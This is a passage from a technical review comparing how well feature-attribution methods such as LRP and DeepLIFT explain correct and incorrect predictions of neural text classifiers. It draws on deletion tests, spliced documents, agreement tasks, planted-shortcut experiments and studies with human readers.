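The soft versions do better, but even their best average is slightly above one half. Ties may explain some of the low values, because the formulas replace negative changes with zero. An explanation and its random counterpart can then both score zero, which doesn't count as a preference for the explanation. Still, on a single text these measures are weak evidence of whether an explanation is better than random scores. They are more useful when averaged over many texts, which is a reason to be careful with small groups of errors.

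DeepLIFT's rank among the five methods depends on the measure. It comes first under soft comprehensiveness, fourth under ordinary comprehensiveness and last under both versions of sufficiency. Zhao and Aletras set out to compare measures, not explanation methods, and a reference of zeros was a poor choice for BERT in the tests with planted words. Their results are therefore not firm evidence for or against DeepLIFT.

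Diagnosticity also rests on the assumption that a method's explanation is probably more faithful than random scores. This assumption seems safe for correct predictions, where LRP and several other methods have clearly beaten random deletion. It is less safe for incorrect predictions, where the squared gradient does worse than random.

### Results on transformers

The deletion results that separate correct from incorrect predictions come from tests of convolutional networks and LSTMs between 2016 and 2019. The LSTM was wrong so often that its errors may differ from those of a transformer that misclassifies one review in twenty. A weak classifier probably misclassifies many easy texts because of a few misleading words, and deleting those words can correct the prediction.

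Two 2025 transformer studies, one by You and colleagues and one by Bakish and colleagues, also removed or restored tokens in order of relevance. The results for the newer LRP rules were mixed. Neither study separates correct predictions from incorrect ones, nor do Zhao and Aletras in their main comparisons of the measures.

The averages in such studies mostly reflect correct predictions. Zhao and Aletras's news classifier has an F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false classifications, of 93.6 per cent. If it misclassifies about 6 per cent of the 7,600 test articles, it makes around 450 errors. That is enough for a separate deletion test, but too few to affect the overall average much. Anyone with the saved predictions and deletion results from such a study could separate the results for correct and incorrect predictions without running the model again.

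## Testing relevance where the important words are known

Some tests keep sentences intact to avoid the damage that deleting words does to a text. The tester builds or selects texts where it is known in advance which part causes the prediction, computes each word's relevance, and checks whether the word with the highest relevance is in that part. If it is, the method scores a hit.

In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) designed two such tests and ran them on LRP, DeepLIFT and several other explanation methods. They were wary of comparing relevance scores with words that people had marked as important, because a classifier may rely on words that no reader would choose, such as surnames.

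### Documents spliced from several sources

For topic and sentiment classifiers, Poerner and colleagues cut the test texts into sentences, shuffled them, and joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents. If a classifier assigns a hybrid to the space newsgroup, the evidence for space should lie mainly in sentences from space posts. An explanation method scores a hit if the word it ranks as most relevant to the predicted class comes from one of those sentences.

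The experiments used five networks trained on newsgroup posts and five trained to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The architectures were a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM, a GRU, a QGRU and a QLSTM. The GRU is a gated recurrent network simpler than the LSTM. The QGRU and QLSTM are variants that apply a convolution to the words and then combine the results through gates. Both LRP and DeepLIFT used the signal-takes-all rule for the gates, and DeepLIFT used a reference of zeros.

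The strongest competing method was the paper's own, LIMSSE. It runs the classifier on 3,000 random snippets of one to six words from the text, then fits a linear model that predicts the class score from the words in each snippet. Each word's weight in the linear model is its relevance.

The table gives the percentage of hits, with Yelp before the slash and newsgroups after it. All the methods explain the class score.

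| Method | GRU | QGRU | LSTM | QLSTM | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 92 / 82 | 87 / 83 | 91 / 79 | 84 / 85 | 86 / 89 |
| DeepLIFT | 91 / 82 | 89 / 83 | 94 / 78 | 85 / 84 | 87 / 89 |
| LIMSSE | 94 / 85 | 94 / 87 | 93 / 83 | 93 / 86 | 91 / 89 |
| Gradient times input | 88 / 79 | 85 / 76 | 81 / 59 | 77 / 72 | 86 / 89 |
| Integrated gradients | 84 / 81 | 90 / 68 | 85 / 60 | 87 / 68 | 87 / 89 |
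| Occlusion, one word | 80 / 78 | 71 / 73 | 74 / 60 | 84 / 77 | 61 / 82 |
| Squared gradient | 61 / 45 | 68 / 47 | 67 / 25 | 70 / 33 | 68 / 79 |
| Random word | 69 / 20 | 67 / 19 | 70 / 22 | 69 / 22 | 66 / 21 |

The newsgroup figures are more informative than the Yelp figures, because Yelp has only two classes, so a random word from a Yelp hybrid is a hit two times in three. On newsgroups, LRP and DeepLIFT score almost the same, only a few points below LIMSSE, which needs thousands of runs per text. LRP and gradient times input score identically on the CNN, as expected mathematically for a ReLU network, but LRP scores 20 points higher on the LSTM.

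Occlusion did surprisingly badly, and on the Yelp CNN it scored lower than picking a word at random. Ten sentences of a review often repeat the same evidence, so removing one word may change little. When Poerner and colleagues removed seven neighbouring words at a time, occlusion's score on the Yelp LSTM rose from 74 to 93 per cent. Occlusion was the upper end of the scale in the deletion tests on film reviews, but those texts were single sentences.

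On Yelp, explaining the CNN's class probability instead of its class score raised the result for gradient times input from 86 to 95 per cent. If the network's two class scores had been mirror images, both versions would have ranked the words in the same order. Two-class training evidently doesn't guarantee that symmetry, so subtracting the other class's relevances can be worthwhile even with two classes.

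The hybrid test has no results for clear errors. Poerner and colleagues discarded every hybrid whose predicted class matched none of its sentences, because no word in it could have counted as a hit. This removed under 0.1 per cent of the Yelp hybrids but 14 to 20 per cent of the newsgroup ones. They also tested the methods on 188 newsgroup posts with words marked by people, again leaving out the misclassified ones. LRP's most relevant word was among the marked words in 72 to 85 per cent of the remaining posts and DeepLIFT's in 70 to 84 per cent, depending on the network.

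### Agreement between subject and verb

The important word is also known when a verb must agree with its subject. In "the children with the telescope are home", the verb is plural because "children" is plural. Poerner and colleagues took sentences from Wikipedia, cut them off before the verb, and trained networks to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. They report accuracies of 98.5 to 99.1 per cent, so the networks must usually have identified the subject.

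When a prediction is correct, the most relevant word should be the subject. LRP ranked the subject highest in 86 to 91 per cent of cases and DeepLIFT in 85 to 91 per cent. LIMSSE did so in only 62 to 67 per cent, because a six-word snippet is often too short to connect a verb with a distant subject. These figures are less impressive when compared with a simple rule that always picks the last word before the verb, which found the subject in 66 or 67 per cent of cases.

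If the network predicts a singular verb after a plural subject, the subject can hardly be the evidence for "singular", so wrong predictions need a different rule. Poerner and colleagues counted a hit when the method gave the highest relevance to a noun with the predicted number, whether or not the prediction was right. For example, if the network predicts a singular verb after "the children with the telescope", the error probably comes from "telescope", and a method that gives "telescope" the highest relevance scores a hit.

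Each cell in the next table gives the percentage of hits under this rule, first for correct predictions and then for wrong ones. Cell decomposition, a method for recurrent networks, measures how much each word adds to the part of the memory that is kept until the end of the text.

| Method | GRU | QGRU | LSTM | QLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 95 / 58 | 95 / 60 | 91 / 52 | 95 / 63 |
| DeepLIFT | 95 / 59 | 95 / 59 | 90 / 52 | 95 / 63 |
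| Cell decomposition | 90 / 52 | 93 / 58 | 92 / 57 | 96 / 63 |
| LIMSSE | 75 / 52 | 74 / 53 | 82 / 55 | 75 / 53 |
| Integrated gradients | 94 / 54 | 92 / 51 | 83 / 46 | 89 / 52 |
| Occlusion, one word | 94 / 50 | 88 / 44 | 89 / 46 | 88 / 47 |
| Gradient times input | 85 / 42 | 66 / 34 | 81 / 46 | 59 / 36 |
| Squared gradient | 52 / 9 | 27 / 11 | 73 / 19 | 22 / 19 |
| Last word before the verb | 76 / 21 | 77 / 27 | 76 / 25 | 77 / 26 |
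| Random word | 33 / 12 | 33 / 13 | 33 / 12 | 33 / 12 |

Every method scores far lower on wrong predictions, but the test is also much harder on them. When the prediction is correct, the subject always has the predicted number, so at least one word can score a hit. When the prediction is wrong, the subject never qualifies, and sometimes no other noun does either. Suppose a network predicts a singular verb after "the committees that he had chaired". The word "he" may have caused the error, but a method that highlights it scores a miss because it isn't a noun. The highest possible score on wrong predictions is therefore below 100 per cent by an unknown amount.

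LRP, however, beats the last-word rule by 15 to 19 points on correct predictions and by 27 to 37 points on wrong ones. Each network made about 20,000 errors, so these margins can't be due to chance. LRP and DeepLIFT therefore often point to a word that could have caused the mistake, and more often than gradient times input or occlusion do.

The rule for errors is lenient in that it counts any noun with the predicted grammatical number as a hit. LIMSSE tends to highlight such nouns wherever they appear in the sentence. It trails LRP by 20 points on the GRU's correct predictions but by only 6 on the GRU's errors, and it is slightly ahead on the LSTM's errors. A hit on an error therefore shows only that the highlighted word has the predicted number, and the network may not have relied on it. The published formula also counts present-tense verbs with the predicted number, although the description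 mentions only nouns.

This test used automatic tools to identify the subjects and the grammatical number of each word, as Arras and colleagues did when they tested LRP on transformers in 2025. They acknowledge that their parser makes some mistakes, which would make the explanations look less accurate than they are, but they don't expect this to affect the comparison between methods much.

### Errors with two competing nouns

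Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, applied LRP to an LSTM language model to explain the difference between its scores for two verb forms, such as the score of "are" minus that of "is" after "The keys on the table". Hao used sentences built from fixed templates so that the relevance of each position could be averaged over many sentences.

| Template | Example | Correct verb form | Subject most relevant | Other noun most relevant |
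|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The senators laugh | 100% | 65% | |
| Prepositional phrase | The surgeon in front of the ministers laughs | 84% | 32% | 28% |
| Subject relative clause | The customer that hates the dancer laughs | 87% | 46% | 21% |
| Object relative clause | The officers that the parents hate laugh | 69% | 16% | 22% |

The last two columns ignore the sign of the relevance. In most templates, the subject had clearly more relevance than the other noun when the model chose the right verb form, and the two were closer to equal when it chose the wrong one. If one noun is singular and the other plural, nearly equal contributions in opposite directions almost cancel, leaving little information about number. Hao concludes that the model makes these errors when it doesn't clearly distinguish the subject from the competing noun.

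There were two exceptions. In object relative clauses, the other noun had more relevance than the subject even when the prediction was right, and Hao concludes that the model can't handle this construction. The other exception was templates such as "The manager that the skater admires", where the subject, "skater", had more relevance than "manager" even when the prediction was wrong.

Hao traced this second exception to the verb "like", which the model chose too often because it is also a preposition and fits many contexts. Wrongly choosing "like" accounted for 55 to 63 per cent of the errors in this type of sentence, while the model never wrongly chose "likes". Without the "like" sentences, the exception disappeared and accuracy rose from 90 to 94 per cent in the version with "that". The relevances had differed between mistakes about the subject and mistakes caused by the candidate verb,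 and the accuracy figures, which don't depend on LRP, support this distinction. The candidate verb isn't part of the input, so highlighting input words couldn't have shown this cause directly.

The word "the" often had about as much relevance as the nouns, though it is the same before singular and plural nouns. Hao suggests that the model uses "the" to adjust the strength of the noun beside it. But LRP may instead have assigned some of the noun's contribution to "the", and we can't tell from the relevances alone which explanation is right.

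Poerner and colleagues assume that an accurate network relies on the subject and use this to judge LRP, whereas Hao assumes that LRP is accurate and uses it to judge whether the network relies on the subject. The near-equal relevance of two nouns is therefore evidence about the cause of an error only to the extent that LRP has proved reliable elsewhere.

### Networks with known workings

A tester can avoid this circularity by setting the network's weights by hand. Hao (2020) did this for four small LSTMs in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, so every step of their computation was known. One network decides whether a string contains more a's than b's by counting up for each a and down for each b. Another detects certain pairs of letters in order, such as an a with a b anywhere after it.

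Hao tested LRP, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and the plain gradient, but not DeepLIFT. All five methods gave some wrong explanations. For the string "aacb", the relevant letters are the two a's and the b, yet some explanations highlighted the c or missed an a. LRP could also give every letter a relevance of zero when values inside the network were rounded to zero.

The counting network also shows how a correct method can fail to explain a prediction. The network's score for "false" is a constant, and it predicts "false" whenever the score for "true" falls below that constant. No letter contributes to a constant, so all the relevances for "false" are zero, even though the b's in "abb" are the reason for the prediction. Explaining the "false" score minus the "true" score would give the b's positive relevance. A text classifier that predicts one class by default when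 it finds little evidence for the others could have the same problem.

These networks solve their tasks perfectly, so there are no errors to explain. They are also far simpler than trained classifiers, and their extreme weights may cause numerical problems that are rare elsewhere. The results show that LRP can fail even when the network's computation is simple, but they don't indicate how often it fails on ordinary text.

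### Planted shortcuts

Bastings and colleagues combined a known cause with an ordinary trained classifier. Their protocol teaches the classifier a shortcut, a simple rule that gives away the label:

1. Take a copy of some real texts and insert a marker that occurs nowhere else in the data, such as "#0" or "#1".
2. Set each copy's label according to its marker, whatever the text says.
3. Add the copies to the ordinary training texts, making the dataset 20 per cent larger, and train the classifier.
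4. Test it on new texts that all contain the marker, and check whether the marker is at the top of each relevance ranking.

In the simplest version, one marker determines the label. In a harder version, the marker affects the label only if another special word is also present. In a third, the label depends on which of two markers comes first.

The protocol requires evidence that the classifier uses the marker. The LSTM and BERT classifiers were at least 99.7 per cent accurate on the marked texts, while classifiers trained without markers were right only half the time. The other words in the marked texts therefore couldn't have produced the high accuracy.

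Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, explain why this check is necessary. If a planted feature merely agrees with labels that the classifier could already predict, the classifier may ignore it, and a faithful explanation would then fail the test. Zhou and colleagues instead keep each original label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. In a two-class task, a classifier that ignores the planted feature can then expect an accuracy of at most

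$$\max(r,\ 1-r)$$

With $r = 0.5$ it can only guess, so a high score proves that it uses the feature. They also warn that a classifier may learn from the absence of a marker, for example by predicting "negative" because it doesn't find the marker for "positive". No word in the text would then be the cause of the prediction. This is unlikely for a single marker with the mixed training data of Bastings and colleagues, because most of the texts contain no marker and must be classified by their content.

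Bastings and colleagues tested the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LIME, but not LRP or DeepLIFT. With a single planted marker word, gradient times input always ranked that word first for the LSTM. When the marker depended on another word in long film reviews, only 35 per cent of the words it ranked highest were planted. For BERT, gradient times input scored only 29 to 59 per cent across all the tests. The length of the gradient, which ranks words the same way as the squared gradient, found 87 to 100 per cent of the planted words for BERT but was much less reliable for the LSTM.

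An unsigned method can succeed here because a marker always supports the prediction and outweighs everything else. The design therefore doesn't test whether a method can distinguish evidence for the prediction from evidence against it. That distinction matters more on misclassified texts, where the squared gradient did worse than random deletion.

In a variant of the test, Bastings and colleagues chose the marker that contradicted the text, so that a favourable review carried the marker for "negative". The classifier then labels the review negative, and the tester knows exactly what caused the error. The results were very similar to those of the main test, so for the methods they covered, a conflict between the shortcut and the rest of the text didn't make the shortcut harder to find. Bastings and colleagues have published their datasets and models, so someone could run LRP and DeepLIFT on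 these artificial errors without training anything new.

### TextFocus

Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, returned to spliced texts and applied them to transformers. They joined two or four texts into a mosaic, half of them from a target class and half from other classes. Positive relevance for the target class should fall in its own texts, and negative relevance should fall in the others. Their score counts all the relevance, not just the top word:

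$$\text{TextFocus} = \frac{P_{\text{in}} + N_{\text{out}}}{P_{\text{in}} + N_{\text{out}} + P_{\text{out}} + N_{\text{in}}}$$

$P$ and $N$ are the amounts of positive and negative relevance, each divided by the length of the text it falls in. "In" refers to texts of the target class and "out" to all other texts. Random relevances score about 0.5.

They tested DeepLIFT and five other methods, but not LRP, on DistilBERT classifiers for three datasets. Integrated gradients scored between 0.83 and 0.94 and LIME between 0.85 and 0.90. DeepLIFT scored about 0.5, no better than chance, and none of the five special tokens they tried as a reference helped consistently.

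This contrasts sharply with DeepLIFT's results on hybrid documents. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because small errors on many unimportant words lower TextFocus but don't affect the choice of top word. The type of network probably matters more. Gradient times input also fell to chance level on DistilBERT, and both methods had trouble with transformers in other tests. Poerner and colleagues' recommendation of DeepLIFT is therefore well supported for convolutional and recurrent classifiers but shouldn't be extended to transformers.

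Mariotti and colleagues normally built mosaics only from texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. As a check, they also built mosaics from misclassified tweets in a dataset labelled with six emotions. The scores were still high, but lower and more variable than for correctly classified tweets.

The drop doesn't show that explanations get worse on errors. If the classifier predicts "love" for a tweet labelled "joy", a faithful method may find little evidence for joy in it, and TextFocus penalises the method for reporting this. A better test for errors would group the tweets by predicted class. A faithful method should then assign relevance for "love" to the tweets classified as "love", whatever their true labels.

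### From planted causes to natural errors

A planted marker is a single, decisive word, but natural errors often occur when several words give the classifier weak, conflicting evidence. A method that always finds the marker could still rank those weaker words badly. Natural errors can also come from a word that the classifier failed to use, such as "never" in "it never fails to engage us". Tests based on hits can't represent such errors because they require the cause to be a word with high relevance.

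The agreement errors are more realistic because nobody planted them, but grammar only narrows down their possible causes. Identifying the actual cause would take a further experiment. A tester could make the highlighted noun singular, changing "the surgeon in front of the ministers" to "the surgeon in front of the minister", which, unlike deleting the word, leaves a normal sentence. If the network then predicts the right verb form, "ministers" was at least partly responsible for the mistake.

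The same errors could also show whether LRP and DeepLIFT identify evidence against a prediction. When a network wrongly predicts a singular verb, the plural subject should have the lowest relevance, because it is evidence for a plural verb. Poerner and colleagues recorded only the word with the highest relevance, so this test would also require recording the word with the lowest.

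## What people can infer from the highlighted words

Deletion tests and planted markers don't need a human reader, but a developer who investigates an error has to draw a conclusion from the highlighted words. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) tested how well people can do this. They included LRP and DeepLIFT, and the classifier had got half of their texts wrong. Both methods gave acceptable evidence only for correct predictions, which is a less favourable result than that of the deletion tests.

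### Nine methods and two classifiers

One convolutional network sorts Amazon product reviews into positive and negative, and the other sorts abstracts from the preprint server arXiv into computer science, mathematics and physics. Both have 50 filters for each of three phrase lengths (two, three and four words) and a hidden layer of 150 ReLU units before the class scores. Their F1 scores were 0.90 for reviews and 0.94 for abstracts.

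LRP used the epsilon rule and DeepLIFT used a reference of zeros. Each had one version that selected single words and another that selected phrases of two to four words by adding up the relevances of their words. Random words and random phrases served as baselines. LIME removes random sets of words from a text, runs the classifier on the altered copies (5,000 here), and fits a linear model whose weights serve as word relevances. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni added two methods of their own, Grad-CAM-Text and decision trees, which both select phrases.

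Each of the three tasks used 100 texts per dataset, 50 that the classifier got right and 50 that it got wrong. Crowdworkers judged the reviews, with three answers per question. Graduates and postgraduate students in technical subjects judged the abstracts, with one answer per question.

### Guessing the predicted class

In the main task, participants saw only the three words or phrases with the highest relevance for the predicted class and guessed the text's class. A guess that matched the classifier's prediction earned 1 point if the participant was confident and 0.5 if not. A guess that didn't match lost the same amount, and "no preference" scored zero. When the classifier was wrong, participants therefore earned points by choosing the same wrong class. The classifier had given every prediction a probability above 0.9, including the wrong ones.

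| Evidence shown | Amazon, correct | Amazon, errors | arXiv, correct | arXiv, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Random phrases | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| LRP, words | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| LRP, phrases | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| DeepLIFT, phrases | 0.47 | −0.01 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| LIME, words | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
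| Grad-CAM-Text, phrases | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Decision trees, phrases | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.32 |

On the Amazon reviews, LRP and DeepLIFT did better than random phrases when the network's prediction was correct, but not when it was wrong. One review, labelled positive but classified as negative, complains that the songs listed for a hip hop CD aren't on it. LRP and DeepLIFT both ranked "it", "bought" and a full stop highest, and a reader can't infer the class from these. Grad-CAM-Text selected "n't even on the" and "not what I was", which at least sound like a complaint.

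The results for the abstracts fit this less well. For incorrect predictions, LRP phrases scored 0.39, higher than phrases from decision trees and almost as high as those from Grad-CAM-Text, although Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe those two methods as class-discriminative whether or not the prediction is correct.

Random phrases also did surprisingly well on these errors. Participants who saw them tended to choose the network's wrong class instead of the abstract's true class, probably because many of the misclassified abstracts read like the wrong class. One published example, about logic circuits, counts as physics, but the network assigned it to computer science, and many readers would probably do the same.

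The gain over random phrases is therefore more informative than the raw score. On abstracts, LRP phrases scored 0.17 above random phrases for correct predictions and 0.14 above for errors, so the method helped about equally in both groups. The gains for DeepLIFT phrases were 0.15 and 0.03. On Amazon reviews, LRP phrases scored 0.32 above random phrases for correct predictions but 0.04 below them for errors.

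Differences of about 0.1 are not reliable. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.8, the difference between two averages of 50 answers has a standard error of about 0.16. LRP and DeepLIFT also chose the same three words and the same three phrases as their strongest evidence in all four examples that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni print in full. Their single-word versions scored 0.26 and 0.37 on correct Amazon predictions, but much of that gap may be noise.

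### Single words against phrases

Some of the poor results for LRP and DeepLIFT reflect how little readers can infer from a single word. On the abstracts, even random phrases scored higher overall (0.29) than the most relevant single words from either method (0.26). This advantage came from the incorrect predictions, since the single words scored slightly higher on the correct ones. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend always showing the most relevant words in context.

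Context doesn't explain the Amazon errors, because phrases from LRP and DeepLIFT did no better there than random ones. LIME scores words by the effect of removing them, and its words scored 0.64 on errors in both datasets, more than LRP or DeepLIFT scored even on correct predictions. The texts evidently contained recognisable words that affected the output, so we can't assume that the network relied on words no reader would recognise.

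LIME fits the probability, while LRP explains the class score, and in the deletion tests that difference mattered for errors. But Grad-CAM-Text also starts from the class score, and it scored 0.66 on the Amazon errors. It gives feature $k$ an effect of

$$E_k = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_k}\Big)\, x_k$$

where $s$ is the class score and $x_k$ is the feature's value after max-pooling. In a ReLU network, LRP's relevance for the feature is also the gradient times the value, apart from the effects of $\varepsilon$ and the biases. The two methods therefore largely agree about which features supported the class, and the gap between 0.66 and 0.08 must arise mostly on the way from features to phrases.

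Grad-CAM-Text assigns a feature's full effect to every word in the phrase that the feature detects, and it ignores features that count against the class. LRP divides a feature's relevance in proportion to each word's contribution, which can produce large numbers when contributions cancel. Suppose two words contribute +3 and −2.9 to a filter, so that its value is 0.1, and its relevance is also 0.1. LRP gives the words +3 and −2.9. If another filter has a value and a relevance of 1, with equal contributions from two words, each word gets only 0.5. LRP then ranks a word from a nearly inactive filter above the words that contributed most to the class. Adding up relevances over a phrase cancels the excess only if the phrase contains both words, and a search for the highest total favours phrases that leave out the negative word.

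This mechanism would explain fragments such as "! I bought it", but it is an inference. A simple test would be to repeat the task with the detected phrases ranked by the LRP relevance of their features, without computing relevance for single words. The published results cover only one LRP rule and one DeepLIFT reference input, so they don't show that every form of LRP or DeepLIFT fails to explain incorrect predictions.

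### Recognition is not the same as use

The task measures whether people recognise the predicted class in the evidence. A method could do well by picking words that are typical of that class, even if they had no influence on the prediction. The decision trees partly have this weakness. They imitate the network's last layers, but they assign a phrase to a class based on how its feature correlates with the class scores across the training texts, so the phrase is likely to suit the class in general, regardless of its effect in this text.

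A faithful method can also fail the task, because someone who sees only the name "henry" couldn't guess that a classifier had assigned the post to the space category.

Readers have trouble with such words in real classifiers too. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) tested people on words that seem to express the opposite sentiment from the one they support in a sentiment classifier. Without added explanations, only half the participants correctly judged which sentiment a word supported, which is no better than guessing. Most of the explanations tested improved these judgements significantly, so readers may need information about the training data as well as a highlighted word.

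### Choosing the better classifier

In another task, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni showed participants the same text twice, with highlights from a good classifier and from a worse one that had predicted the same class. They asked which classifier seemed more reasonable. The worse Amazon classifier was trained for only one pass through the data, and the worse arXiv classifier was trained on only one narrow topic from each subject, such as quantum physics for physics.

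No method did significantly better than random highlights on Amazon, and the crowdworkers hardly agreed. On the abstracts, LRP phrases scored 0.24 and DeepLIFT phrases 0.22 when both classifiers were right, but −0.01 and −0.10 when both were wrong. The guessing task showed the same pattern. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that even a good classifier's evidence for a wrong prediction is usually unconvincing, so readers who expect sensible highlights from the better classifier can't use them to identify it when both are wrong.

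Presentation also affected the answers. Between explanations of similar quality, participants preferred the one with more highlights. Some said they had penalized fragments that crossed a sentence boundary, such as "algorithm. In this paper, we".

### Helping with uncertain predictions

The remaining task used predictions with a probability below 0.7. This time, participants had to guess the true class from the predicted class, the probabilities, three pieces of evidence and three of counter-evidence, without seeing the text.

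| Evidence and counter-evidence | Amazon, correct | Amazon, errors | arXiv, correct | arXiv, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random phrases | 0.54 | −0.55 | 0.29 | −0.25 |
| LRP, words | 0.50 | −0.54 | 0.33 | −0.44 |
| LRP, phrases | 0.60 | −0.43 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
| DeepLIFT, phrases | 0.59 | −0.49 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| LIME, words | 0.50 | −0.45 | 0.31 | −0.34 |

The scores on errors are negative because participants mostly followed the classifier. Someone who always followed it confidently would score 1 on correct predictions and −1 on errors, averaging zero. LRP phrases averaged 0.17 on the abstracts, the highest of any method, and 0.08 on the reviews, just behind decision trees at 0.10.

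Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni attribute this success partly to how LRP explains wrong predictions. Its evidence for a wrong class is often unconvincing, so readers notice the counter-evidence, which may point to the true class. In one case, the network classified a computer science abstract as physics, and LRP's evidence for physics included the machine learning phrases "armed bandit settings with" and "derive policy gradients". The participant confidently and correctly chose computer science.

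The scores give this explanation little support. On misclassified abstracts, LRP phrases did no better than random phrases (−0.26 against −0.25). They did better only on correct predictions (0.60 against 0.29). LRP phrases therefore helped mainly by reassuring people when the classifier was right, which is somewhat useful when a prediction is uncertain but doesn't help people find errors.

The physics example counted in LRP's favour here, but it would have counted against LRP in the guessing task, because the participant didn't choose the predicted class. Readers can suspect that something is wrong when the highlighted words clearly belong to another subject, whether or not those words show what the network relied on.

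### When readers see the whole text

Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, showed crowdworkers whole texts with the most relevant words highlighted and asked them to guess the classifier's output, whatever they thought the right answer was. The classifiers were small feedforward networks, one for the sentiment of film reviews and one for telling posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The study did not include LRP or DeepLIFT, but it was also concerned with errors.

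The table gives the percentage of correct guesses with ten highlighted words. It combines the published figures for the two kinds of correct prediction and the two kinds of error. Occlusion here measures the effect on the predicted class's probability, and the gradient keeps its sign.

| Highlighted words | Film reviews, correct | Film reviews, errors | Newsgroups, correct | Newsgroups, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
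| Random | 57 | 47 | 66 | 51 |
| LIME, 500 samples | 82 | 75 | 75 | 80 |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 90 | 80 | 79 | 67 |
| Occlusion | 92 | 81 | 73 | 74 |
| Gradient | 91 | 77 | 77 | 77 |

People could often guess the classifier's prediction from the highlighted words, even when that prediction was wrong. On film reviews, highlighting words chosen by occlusion instead of random words raised the share of correct guesses by about 35 percentage points, both when the classifier was right and when it was wrong. On newsgroup posts, occlusion and the gradient helped more when the classifier was wrong. Nguyen considers errors more revealing because a reader who simply judges the text will guess the wrong prediction unless the highlights are persuasive.

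Nguyen also compared people's guesses with a deletion test, which removes an explanation's top ten words one after another and measures the average fall in the predicted class's probability. On film reviews, this measure had a correlation of 0.29 to 0.37 with the share of correct guesses when the classifier was wrong, and of about 0.15 when it was right. When Nguyen replaced eight of the ten words chosen by the gradient with random ones, correct guesses fell from 77 to 58 per cent on the classifier's errors and from 91 to 69 per cent on its correct predictions. Highlights were thus more useful to readers when the words had more influence on the classifier, though the correlations are moderate at best.

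In one exception, the film review network mistook a negative review for a positive one, and occlusion highlighted words including "unhappy", "quentin" and "clint". The network had learned from its training reviews to associate such names with praise. Most crowdworkers guessed wrong, even though the highlighted words had raised the probability of a positive label. Nguyen suggests also showing how often each word occurs in each class and which words count against the prediction.

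### What readers already believe

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, object that participants in studies like Nguyen's may answer from their own beliefs about the text. If the classifier is usually right, their answers will match its predictions even without the explanation. The objection is weaker for the misclassified texts in Nguyen's study, because a reader's own judgement would usually differ from the classifier's prediction.

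The experiment used reading comprehension, where a model marks the passage that answers a question. One model was accurate. Another was trained to pick the first occurrence of the question's last word, which made it wrong most of the time. Participants tried to predict each model's answer, with or without the ten most relevant tokens highlighted.

| Highlights | Accurate model | Mostly wrong model |
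|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 16% |
| Integrated gradients | 84% | 58% |
| Gradient | 79% | 69% |

Both methods helped with both models, but integrated gradients helped more with the accurate model, while the other method helped more with the less accurate one, whose answers most needed explaining. A researcher who tested only the accurate model would have recommended integrated gradients, the less helpful method for the other model. Comparisons of LRP with DeepLIFT could mislead in the same way if the classifier labels nearly all the test texts correctly.

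Not every study finds that people can predict a model's output. In the Yin and Neubig study, people's accuracy was close to chance when GPT-2 was wrong. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) let participants edit texts and watch how a classifier's predictions and explanations changed, then asked them to predict its output on new texts. Access to explanations didn't improve their accuracy, even with a linear classifier, whose explanations are faithful by construction. Predicting output on new texts is harder because people must learn how the classifier behaves in general.

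### Using highlights to catch mistakes

People who rely on a classifier often want to know whether to accept its answer. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, asked 480 people to predict, on a four-level scale, how many others would find a comment toxic. The researchers chose the comments so that the classifier would be wrong on half of them according to the original labels. According to new labels they collected later, it was right on only 37.5 per cent.

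Participants chose the right level for 54.4 per cent of comments without any help, 52.5 per cent with the classifier's prediction, and 52.4 per cent with the prediction and highlights. With the prediction, they were more accurate where the classifier was right and less accurate where it was wrong, and adding highlights did not significantly change this. The highlights came from a network trained to select toxic passages, so these results do not test LRP or DeepLIFT.

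Carton and colleagues also tried highlighting only the most toxic passage, and highlighting toxic keywords chosen by a different, much simpler classifier. Neither change made a significant difference to accuracy. The keywords didn't necessarily reflect the prediction on the screen, so faithful highlighting had no visible benefit for readers in this study.

Highlights did change the kind of mistake people made. When shown without a prediction, they reduced the share of comments whose toxicity people overestimated from 17.9 to 13.3 per cent, but increased the share whose toxicity people underestimated from 27.6 to 35.3 per cent. Carton and colleagues suspect that readers paid less attention to text that wasn't highlighted. This is a risk for anyone investigating why a classifier misclassified a sentence such as "it never fails to engage us", because the reader needs to notice the word the classifier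 neglected.

Other studies have found that explanations can do harm when a model is wrong. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020), people tried to guess which wrong label a classifier had given an image. They were right 73 per cent of the time without visual explanations and 63 per cent with them. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that when the AI was wrong, explanations based on input features made people less accurate than they were without AI. Explanations based on similar examples did not reduce their accuracy.

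### Newer models, few errors

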